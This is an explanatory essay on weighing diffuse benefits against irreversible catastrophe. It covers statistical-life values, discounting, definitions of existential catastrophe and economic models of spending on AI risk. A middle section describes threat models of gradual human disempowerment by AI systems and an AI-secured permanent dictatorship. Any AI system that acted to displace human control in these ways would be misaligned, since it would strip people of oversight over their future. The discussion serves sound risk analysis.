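# Weighing Diffuse Benefits Against Irreversible Catastrophe

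## How benefits are weighed against harms for a hazardous product

Net-benefit reasoning is a way to decide whether to allow an activity that does both good and harm. Its users add up the expected benefits to everyone, subtract the expected harms, and accept the activity if the result is positive. Governments reason this way about cars, medicines and air pollution. Makers of hazardous products have often argued similarly that their product's benefits to many people outweigh its harms to some. The benefit in such an argument is usually diffuse, meaning that it reaches a very large number of people and is often small for each of them.

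The same argument now bears on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The newsletter Platypus Economics describes developers who expect rapid growth and better medicine, and insiders who worry about attacks on computer networks, engineered pathogens and systems that humans struggle to control. The most extreme of these worries is existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control over their future and cannot regain it. Whether net-benefit reasoning can handle a possible loss of that size depends on why it works for smaller ones.

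### An invented drug

A hypothetical drug has 10 million users. Each gains $1,000 worth of better health and fewer lost working days, for a total benefit of $10 billion. The drug also kills 200 users, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. If a regulator counts each death as a $10 million loss, the total harm is $2 billion, so the benefits exceed the harms by $8 billion and the drug passes.

The figure of 200 is an expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Each user has a 1-in-50,000 chance of dying, so among 10 million users the expected number of deaths is 200. Each user also expects to gain. If a death is valued at $10 million, a 1-in-50,000 chance of dying counts as a $200 loss, which is less than the $1,000 benefit. Much of the method's moral appeal comes from the fact that every user has a reason to agree before anyone knows who will die.

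A product passes a benefit-cost test if its total benefits exceed its total costs. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that those who gain could then in principle compensate those who lose, so everyone could end up better off. The test does not require anyone to pay this compensation. Because it also ignores how gains and losses are distributed among people, EPA treats it as one of several inputs to a decision.

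According to Platypus Economics, airbags cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, which is $1.2 million per life saved. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $50 billion.

### Where the $10 million comes from

The $10 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. EPA illustrates it with 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The example doesn't show what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. EPA's rules reduce risks of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and whether the same value applies to much larger risks is a separate question.

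Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mostly from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job would together earn an extra $10 million a year and face one additional expected death, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Other researchers use surveys to ask people how they would trade money for risk. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) combined 26 estimates of both kinds, ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars, and arrived at a mean of $10.7 million. The studies appeared between 1974 and 1991, and EPA concedes that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error.

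Other American agencies use higher figures. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central value as $14.1 million, within a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the transport department's current value as $14.2 million. The choice of number is also open to political dispute. The US consumer product regulator, CPSC (2026), withdrew its own VSL guidance less than two years after publishing it, partly because the guidance seemed to inflate benefits in favour of regulation. These differences don't change the result for the invented drug, because even at $30.23 million a death the harm is about $6 billion, well below the $10 billion gain.

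EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people see it, including whether it is voluntary, whether it is new, and whether it is ordinary or catastrophic. It warns that applying a VSL from one kind of risk to another may introduce bias, but its scientific advisers found enough evidence to adjust the VSL only for timing. This gap in the evidence matters more when many people could die together, because analysts by default apply a VSL drawn largely from workplace risks to those deaths too.

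### Discounting and diminishing returns

Benefits and harms rarely arrive at the same time, so analysts convert future amounts into present ones by discounting. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British finance ministry, set out the conversion for a given year *t*:

present value = (expected benefits − expected costs) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets it at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years: 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of catastrophe, and 2% because people will probably be richer later and get less out of each extra pound. At that rate, £100 in 30 years counts as about £36 today. Effects on health and life get a lower rate of 1.5%, on the ground that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, so £100 worth of health in 30 years counts as about £64 today.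 If the invented drug killed its 200 victims 30 years after treatment, discounting at the lower rate would reduce the estimated harm from $2 billion to about $1.3 billion.

Discounting for impatience becomes an ethical matter over long periods. For appraisals that run beyond 50 years, HM Treasury asks for a second calculation that leaves out impatience. It follows the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which found it indefensible to use impatience to justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Freeman and Groom would drop the second calculation and have officials publish the undiscounted gains and losses over time, so that people can debate fairness separately.

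The 1% for catastrophe covers only disruptions, such as natural disasters, that have no direct connection with the project under review but could cut short the benefits of any project. If a project might itself cause a catastrophe, its appraisal needs to count that chance as a harm. For the largest projects, Freeman and Groom advise against relying too heavily on a standard table of discount rates and recommend working out the effects on welfare explicitly.

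Diminishing returns to wealth, the source of the 2%, also affect the sum within a single year. An extra $1,000 helps someone with little money much more than it helps a millionaire. Under a common assumption called logarithmic utility, equal percentage rises are worth the same. In an example from Platypus Economics, going from $50,000 to $55,000 is as good as going from $5 million to $5.5 million. The Treasury uses this assumption in its discount rate, so an extra pound is worth half as much to people once they are twice as rich. When it compares richer and poorer people in the same year, it assumes a steeper decline, and the pound is worth about 41% as much to someone twice as rich. Freeman and Groom would use one figure, about 42%, for both purposes.

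An extra dollar does less good the more money a person already has, which favours diffuse benefits. Ten billion dollars shared among 10 million people of ordinary means does more good than the same sum given to one of them. These diminishing returns also limit how much more good very large gains can do, which matters when enormous wealth comes with a risk of death.

### Risk and uncertainty

The drug calculation takes its probabilities as known. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated two meanings of the everyday word "risk". He kept the word for a chance that is "a quantity susceptible of measurement" and used "uncertainty" for a chance that nobody can measure. According to Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight*, the distinction matters in practice because people can insure against an outcome when they can determine its probability.

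Once enough people have taken a drug, deaths from it become a risk in Knight's sense, meaning that their probability can be measured. Doctors count the deaths, divide by the number of users, and correct the estimate as the count grows. There are no cases to count for an event that has never happened, so any probability someone gives it is a judgement.

People disagree about what officials should do with estimates they distrust. AP's *EPA says it will stop calculating health care savings* (2026) reports that in January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting soot and ozone, because it thought the estimates conveyed more certainty than it had. It kept estimating the costs to industry. Under the previous administration, it had estimated that reducing soot brought up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. An EPA spokeswoman said that not pricing a benefit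 doesn't mean not valuing it. But leaving a benefit out of the calculation has the same effect as counting it as zero, which favors the side whose effects are priced. A possible catastrophe with no agreed probability can drop out of a calculation in the same way.

### The same sum with everyone at stake

If the drug did not kill 200 of its users but instead carried a 1-in-41-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths would still be 200 (8.2 billion divided by 41 million). At $10 million per death, the expected harm would still be $2 billion. With the same $10 billion benefit, the net gain would still be $8 billion.

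Is it right to treat these two drugs as equal?

There is a real case that it is, because a death is as great a loss to the person who dies in either case, and a regulator who counts every death equally will reach the same total. The 10 million users also have a selfish reason to prefer the second drug, since it is 820 times less likely to kill them. For everyone else, the added risk amounts to about 24 cents each if a life is valued at $10 million.

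The second drug, however, would kill either everyone or no one, so its figure of 200 deaths is not a possible outcome. Whether it passes the test also depends on a probability that nobody could check. Both drugs fail if the harm has been underestimated by more than a factor of five, which means more than 1,000 deaths for the first drug and a chance of extinction above 1 in 8.2 million for the second. Doctors would notice 1,000 deaths where they had expected 200, but no comparable observation would show that the chance of extinction was 1 in 8 million rather than 1 in 41 million.

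### Six assumptions behind the drug calculation

The calculation for the first drug is sensible because several things are true of it that the sum leaves out.

1. The harm is bounded. It has a known upper limit, and it leaves a society able to notice it, stop it and compensate for it. Even if the drug killed every one of its users, more than 8 billion people would remain. The second drug puts all of them at stake.

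2. The risks to individuals are largely independent. One user's death does not make another's more likely, so the actual toll will almost certainly fall between 150 and 250, and the average is a good guide to what will happen. With the second drug everyone shares a single fate. The average is still 200, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from the average, is about 1.3 million deaths, against 14 for the first drug.

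3. The harm shows itself in use. After the first million users there should be about 20 deaths, enough to raise an alarm. The second drug gives no such signal. Had its makers badly misjudged it, so that the true chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000, the drug would still look perfectly safe 999 times out of 1,000.

4. Regulators can withdraw the product. They could in theory withdraw the second drug too, at any time before the catastrophe, but they would have to do it without a single death to point to.

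5. Someone can compensate the victims or their heirs. The first drug produces enough gain to pay each of the 200 families $10 million and leave $8 billion over. Extinction removes the victims, the heirs and the people who would have paid.

6. Someone survives to correct the error. After a drug disaster courts assign blame and legislators tighten the rules for testing, so the next drug is safer. Extinction leaves nobody to do this. Permanent disempowerment leaves survivors who might understand the mistake perfectly well and have no power to undo it.

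The second drug therefore fails five of the six and meets the fourth only nominally. EPA's account of the test, in which winners could in principle compensate losers, depends most directly on the fifth. Under that account, a surplus of $8 billion has a clear meaning when 200 people die, but not if the second drug's catastrophe occurs.

Both drugs have equally diffuse benefits, since the same 10 million people each gain $1,000, but the harm falls on different people. With the first drug, it falls on 200 people who had themselves stood to gain, and the familiar objection is that a minority is harmed for the majority's benefit. With the second, it falls on everyone, and only about one in 820 of those at risk gain. A technology that benefited every person alive would remove the objection that most people bear the risk without benefiting, but it would not restore any of the six assumptions.

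## What makes a loss irreversible, catastrophic or existential

A loss is irreversible if nobody can undo it. An event is catastrophic if it does enormous harm at once, and existential if it takes away all or nearly all of humanity's future. Irreversibility alone can't be what makes extinction different, because the deaths of the drug's 200 users are also irreversible, and we can still weigh those deaths sensibly in a benefit-cost calculation.

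### Two senses of "irreversible"

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can't get the afternoon back. Whether a loss counts as irreversible also depends on how narrowly we describe the act. A government can tear up a highway, but it can't go back and use the land differently in the month it built the road.

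Sunstein keeps two narrower senses of irreversibility. One is a loss of flexibility. Loggers who clear an ancient redwood forest remove the choice of keeping it. That choice has its own value, called option value, if people might later learn that the forest mattered more than they thought. The other sense is the loss of something unique. When a species of tiger dies out, people object that nothing, including money, can replace it. Sunstein means that people value tigers in a different way from money, so expressing the loss in dollars misses part of the objection. He doesn't mean that tigers are infinitely valuable. A loss of flexibility is a reason to spend extra on precautions while knowledge improves, but uniqueness doesn't imply any particular level of spending.

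A loss can be irreversible in either sense and still be small, which is why people don't take special precautions to avoid losing their wisdom teeth. Permanence makes a serious harm worse. It is often a matter of degree, since people can restore some lost forests if they spend enough. Sunstein (2010), *Irreversibility*, extends the same two senses to public health problems such as the overuse of antibiotics.

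### From catastrophic to existential

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) grades a risk by its probability, scope and severity. Scope runs from one person to nearly all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable to endurable to crushing. Crushing harm covers death and a drastic, permanent fall in the quality of life. The Spanish flu and the two world wars were catastrophes by any ordinary standard, but Bostrom notes that they barely show on a graph of world population.

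An existential risk lies at the far end of both scales. Bostrom defines it as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity can't escape: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilised world stuck in a terrible form. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the collapse of civilisation as existential only if it is both global and irreversible.

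Bostrom's definition also covers outcomes that many people wouldn't call catastrophes. If progress permanently levelled off a little above today's standard of living, he would count that as existential, because humanity would have missed the far better lives that mature technology could support. Counting only extinction and permanent disempowerment would be narrower, but even "extinction" depends on who counts as humanity. Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, holds that the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI has the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns finds no clear agreement about what the word means. People who would object to AI replacing humans, however well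 the AI's existence went, are using a narrower meaning of "humanity" than Bostrom's.

### Permanent disempowerment

Humans could lose control of their future without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and workers spend their wages on things they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Tax revenue then comes mostly from machines, so a government has less reason to keep its citizens educated or represented. The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by oil income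 and depends less on its people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or even grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards zero. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and this could end in extinction.

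Either could be permanent, because strikes, votes and revolts work only while somebody depends on the people taking part. Remedies can also backfire. A state that distributes the profits of AI relieves poverty but gains economic leverage over everyone who lives on the payments.

Extinction would be hard to miss while it was happening because people would be dying, but disempowerment might come with fast growth, less crime and better public services. Elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to tell them what to enact and how. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues add that people have nothing to measure the loss against, since nobody has seen a society that didn't depend on human work. The loss might also have no identifiable moment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces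 gradual loss of control to many interacting systems rather than to a single agent or defining event. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. Those figures would show the direction of change, but probably not when it became irreversible.

This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed the outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed most workers, people would keep much of their leverage.

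Relative disempowerment need not kill anyone, so a calculation that counts only deaths, at $10 million each, could put its cost at zero. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life is worse than today. People will agree only if they value control over the future for more than the comfort it brings.

### Five test cases

A loss can be permanent for the person who suffers it but not for society, so whether it counts as irreversible depends partly on whose loss it is.

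| Case | Irreversible? | Catastrophic? | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | Yes, for that person | No | No |
| A lost species | Yes, and it was unique | Sometimes, for an ecosystem | No |
| Lead damage to a generation's minds | Yes for the victims, no for society | Yes, if widespread and serious | No |
| Global collapse, then recovery | The deaths are, the collapse is not | Yes | No, in hindsight |
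| Stable global dictatorship | Only if nobody can ever end it | Yes | Yes, if permanent and grim enough |

Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential risks* describes some personal harms as terminal, among them death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. Such a harm affects one person much as an existential catastrophe affects humanity. But after a single death, relatives can still receive compensation and regulators can still learn from what happened.

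When a tiger species goes extinct, the world loses something unique, along with any use or knowledge people might have gained from it, but humanity's own prospects remain largely intact.

Suppose lead in petrol and paint impaired the minds of everyone born over a 20-year period. The victims might never recover, but society could ban lead, pay compensation and raise the next generation without it. The harm would be permanent for millions of people but still bounded. A poison that left everyone too impaired to trace the cause would not be bounded in the same way, because it would damage society's ability to correct the mistake.

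Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent needs to explain what would prevent recovery. Survivors couldn't be sure whether the collapse was permanent. If they had only a 5% chance of recovering and then did recover, the collapse would look existential by the odds at the time but not in hindsight.

**Dictatorship.** Greaves offers a way to judge an event by those odds. In simplified form, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

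expected value lost because of *C* > *α* × expected value lost through immediate, painless extinction

Both losses are losses in the value of humanity's future, and *α* is a large fraction. Greaves considers 90% a natural choice for *α* and 50% also reasonable. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, extinction would reduce it to 0, and a permanent dictatorship would reduce it to 5. If a new dictatorship has a 95% chance of lasting forever and otherwise does no lasting damage, the expected value falls to 9.75. That is a loss of 90.25, which meets both thresholds. If the chance is only 50%, the loss is 47.5, which is below both.

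In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", powerful AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the regime's inner circle knows. Everyone else keeps organising resistance, with good reason to hope. Greaves holds that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, even though the public might never find out.

### Parfit's comparison

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He himself believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater", in a passage that Bostrom quotes.

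If only deaths count, most people are right that going from peace to a war that kills 99% of humanity is much worse than going from that war to extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, the 99% war kills about 8.1 billion, and killing the survivors adds only 82 million. But the survivors could be the ancestors of everyone still to come. Parfit noted that Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for that long, there would be at least 10^16 future lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people now alive. Parfit's conclusion that the second step is worse would hold even if that figure were a million times too high, because the lost future needs to be worth only about 8 billion lives to make up the difference.

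When nearly all the value at stake lies in the future, Parfit's conclusion holds only if the survivors have a better than roughly even chance of rebuilding. If their chance is one in ten, a war that kills 99% of people has already destroyed nine-tenths of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining tenth.

Bostrom's argument also relies on an impersonal view, on which the value of a life doesn't depend on whether the person already exists or might exist later. On a person-affecting view, we count only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The 10^16 possible lives are then excluded, and the comparison depends largely on the death toll.

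### Reasons beyond the number of lives

In 2017, Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people already alive, and traumatise them. She approached the question as a contractualist. Roughly, contractualists judge an act wrong if someone with something at stake could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She argued that only pain, death and trauma give anyone grounds for such an objection, because people who never exist lose nothing and civilisation is not a person.

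This view leaves a powerful objection to an AI catastrophe that kills billions, but it gives no extra weight to the loss of future generations if nobody survives. It also implies that extinction might wrong nobody if everyone freely and contentedly chose not to have children. Some philosophers reply that contractualism doesn't rule out a possible person having a claim to exist. An awkward consequence is that a couple who decided against having a happy child might then owe that child an explanation. Parfit asked how bad an outcome would be, while Finneron-Burns asked whether causing it would wrong anyone. Part of their disagreement is only apparent, because an outcome can be terrible without wronging anyone.

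Johann Frick agrees that possible people have no claim to be born but still thinks humanity should survive. In his view, humanity is valuable for its own sake, and valuing something in that way includes having reason to preserve it. This resembles Sunstein's second sense of irreversibility, the loss of something that nothing can replace. On this view, the death of the last survivors is a special loss even if we don't multiply by 10^16 possible future lives, and a small population that lasted would be enough to preserve humanity.

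Samuel Scheffler starts from the concerns of people now alive. He imagines everyone becoming infertile, so that humanity dies out although nobody's life is cut short. Many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer or building up an institution, would then lose much of their point, because their value depends on others coming afterwards. People in this example would despair because they know extinction is coming. A sudden extinction would leave them no time to despair, but it would still defeat the projects they cared about.

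Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be bad at all. Greaves reports that some think it would be good on balance because of what humans do to other species, and views that give strong priority to preventing suffering may support the same conclusion. She expects even these sceptics to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential-scale disaster. Someone who is indifferent to extinction can therefore still care greatly about permanent disempowerment.

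### A 10% chance for everyone or certain death for 10%

Suppose humanity had to accept either a 10% chance that everyone dies or the certain death of 10% of people, chosen at random. In both cases each person has a 10% chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is 820 million.

For someone who cares only about personal survival, dying individually is as bad as dying in human extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models this with an individual death rate *m* and an extinction rate *M*. A person survives each period with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), so both rates lower that probability in the same way. For someone who also cares about descendants, extinction is worse, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for the end of the species. In a family whose births exactly offset its individual deaths, *m* drops out of the calculation and only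 *M* remains.

The same difference appears if *F* stands for everything that extinction destroys beyond the deaths themselves, measured in lives:

- The gamble has an expected cost of 0.1 × (8.2 billion + *F*).
- The certain loss costs 0.1 × 8.2 billion.

The gamble is worse by 0.1 × *F*, where *F* is the value of the future lives that extinction would prevent. Using Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the difference is 10^15 lives. On a strict person-affecting view, *F* may be close to zero, and the choice then depends on smaller considerations. After the certain loss, about 7.4 billion people would be left grieving and running a badly damaged world, whereas the gamble offers a 90% chance that nobody dies, so someone who gives *F* no weight could reasonably prefer the gamble.

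### Catastrophe aversion

That calculation does not include catastrophe aversion, which means treating one event that kills many people as worse than the same number of separate deaths. Catastrophe aversion applies to disasters far smaller than extinction.

Suppose a society must accept either 100 certain deaths a year, each in a separate event, or a 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000. Both mean 100 expected deaths a year. A catastrophe-averse planner might count *n* deaths in one event as *n*^1.2 units of harm. A separate death counts as one unit, but 10,000 deaths at once count as about 63,000. The planner would then treat the 1% accident risk as being as bad as about 630 separate deaths a year. Some official safety limits also penalise large accidents more than in proportion to the number of deaths.

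The case for such a penalty is that disasters, unlike scattered deaths, overwhelm hospitals and can wipe out whole communities, along with their languages and traditions. But an analyst can count these harms directly, without giving the deaths themselves extra weight. If the planner does add a penalty for the deaths, society may let as many as 530 more people die in an average year to avoid the possibility of a large accident, even though each of them loses as much as a victim of the accident would.

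A concern for fairness can also conflict with catastrophe aversion, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose one person will certainly die and another is safe. A fairer arrangement would give each an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25% chance of no deaths and a 25% chance of two. If a planner judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, preferring the fairer arrangement means accepting a risk of two deaths in exchange for an equal chance of none, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. A planner who values fairness separately can avoid this conflict by tossing a single coin to decide who dies. This shares the risk equally and still causes exactly one death.

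In 2017, Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed research on public attitudes and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Public attitudes don't settle what is right, but the finding weakens the claim that counting every death equally means ignoring a widely shared moral conviction.

Fairness gives little reason to choose between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same risk either way. Someone who cared only about equal outcomes would even favour the 10% chance of extinction, since it leaves either everyone alive or everyone dead.

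## Putting a price on extinction in a cost-benefit calculation

Economists can put extinction into an ordinary benefit-cost calculation by treating it as a risk of death that everyone runs at the same time. Several authors who have tried this conclude that governments should be far more cautious than they are. They think the method used to evaluate airbags and medicines still works when everyone is at risk, and that officials have failed to apply it.

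### What a 1% risk is worth

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, gives the quickest version of this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so people would give up more than a year's income to eliminate the risk. If the danger falls somewhere in the next 10 to 20 years, they could spread the cost over that period at roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

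Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity in response and lost nearly 4% of GDP. The comparison suggests that societies pay on this scale, but Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The pandemic was also short, and people were reacting to deaths they could see. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, also used the VSL and found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

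The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and money may not be able to do that. Jones therefore adds a formula for what spending achieves:

remaining risk = unavoidable part + avoidable part × e^(−*a* × spending)

The constant *a* measures how effective the spending is. In Jones's central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, or roughly $280 billion a year for the United States. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to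 future generations in any of these runs.

These percentages seem inconsistent with the $10 million value of a life they start from. Jones uses annual consumption of $56,000 as a person's income, so spending 15.8% a year for ten years comes to about $88,000. That spending cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version. One unit of income means ten years' income when Jones calculates what spending achieves, but one year's income when he values a life. If it meant one year's income throughout, the central case would justify no spending, because even the first and most effective dollar would buy only about 60 cents' worth of safety.

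The $100,000 figure still holds despite this problem, but it is an upper limit. How much a society should spend depends on how cheaply it can reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that for AI.

### Leaving out future generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley are more optimistic about what money can buy. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from Ord's estimates, they put an average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster at about 1% over the next decade. They propose a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years and expect it to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

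1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying. The precautions therefore lower each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At a cautious $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

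About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the programme passes the test even if only they are counted. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out future generations. Longtermists, who put great moral weight on the distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many people would never exist. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this view would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. An argument based on the interests of living people avoids this problem, and they think it would achieve almost as much.

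The weak point in the calculation is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to accept that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the programme's costs exceed its benefits if the true cut is below about 0.06 percentage points. Their programme passes the cost-benefit test so easily because they assume roughly ten times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones does in his central case.

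Most of the money would go to defence against pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The pandemic spending has firmer support because it can be based on past events, while there is no similar record for AI. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as Covid-19 in a century, and one estimate put Covid-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year.

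### How long to run a dangerous AI

Both of these calculations ask what safety is worth. A harder problem is whether to use a dangerous technology at all when it could also make everyone much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, imagines a planner who wants the highest expected welfare for everyone. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by a rate *g*, and each year brings a probability *δ* of extinction. The planner chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. After that the AI is off and consumption stays where it is. Expected welfare is proportional to

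e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*)

The first term is the chance of surviving, and *u*(*c*) is a person's yearly welfare from the level of consumption reached, *c*. One more year of AI brings more growth and more risk. The planner should stop when the two balance:

*u*(*c*) ÷ (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* ÷ *δ*

Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra welfare from a little more consumption, so the left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. For Americans today, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the right side is 10. The planner therefore runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

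How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard form called constant relative risk aversion:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1

The number *γ* is the curvature. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. The constant *ū* makes life worth more than death, which is valued at zero. Today's consumption is set to 1.

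With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log *c*. It reaches 10 when log *c* has risen by 4, which means consumption is about 55 times today's level. At 10% growth that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so this planner accepts about a 1-in-3 chance of extinction.

With a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner switches the AI off at that point, after four and a half years and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the threshold would be 5 instead of 10. Americans already value a year of life at 6, so the planner would never switch the AI on, with either curvature.

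People with the same preferences but different incomes would also disagree. At a curvature of 2, someone with half the average consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk, while someone with twice the average would refuse. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR, Jones suggests that poorer countries may be more willing to accept AI's risks and warns that the entrepreneurs who design it may tolerate more risk than the average person. According to Platypus Economics, Jones wrote both papers before going on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, an AI developer.

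### The cut-off for a one-time risk

In a richer version of the model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With it, growth is much faster, but there is a single, immediate chance that everyone dies. The cut-off is the highest chance the planner would accept:

cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

One case can be worked by hand. Suppose AI immediately delivers infinite consumption and the curvature is 2. Yearly welfare is then 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The planner discounts the future at an effective 2% a year, with 1 percentage point for ordinary deaths and 1 for impatience after allowing for births.

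- With AI, and if everyone survives, total welfare is 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350.
- Without AI, the shortfall from the ceiling starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer. Total welfare is 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325.
- The cut-off is 25 ÷ 350, or 7.1%.

Infinite wealth would raise yearly welfare only from 6 to 7, so a planner who otherwise expected no growth would accept at most a 1 in 7 risk of extinction. After discounting the future, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 1 in 14.

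Jones calculated the cut-off for several cases:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

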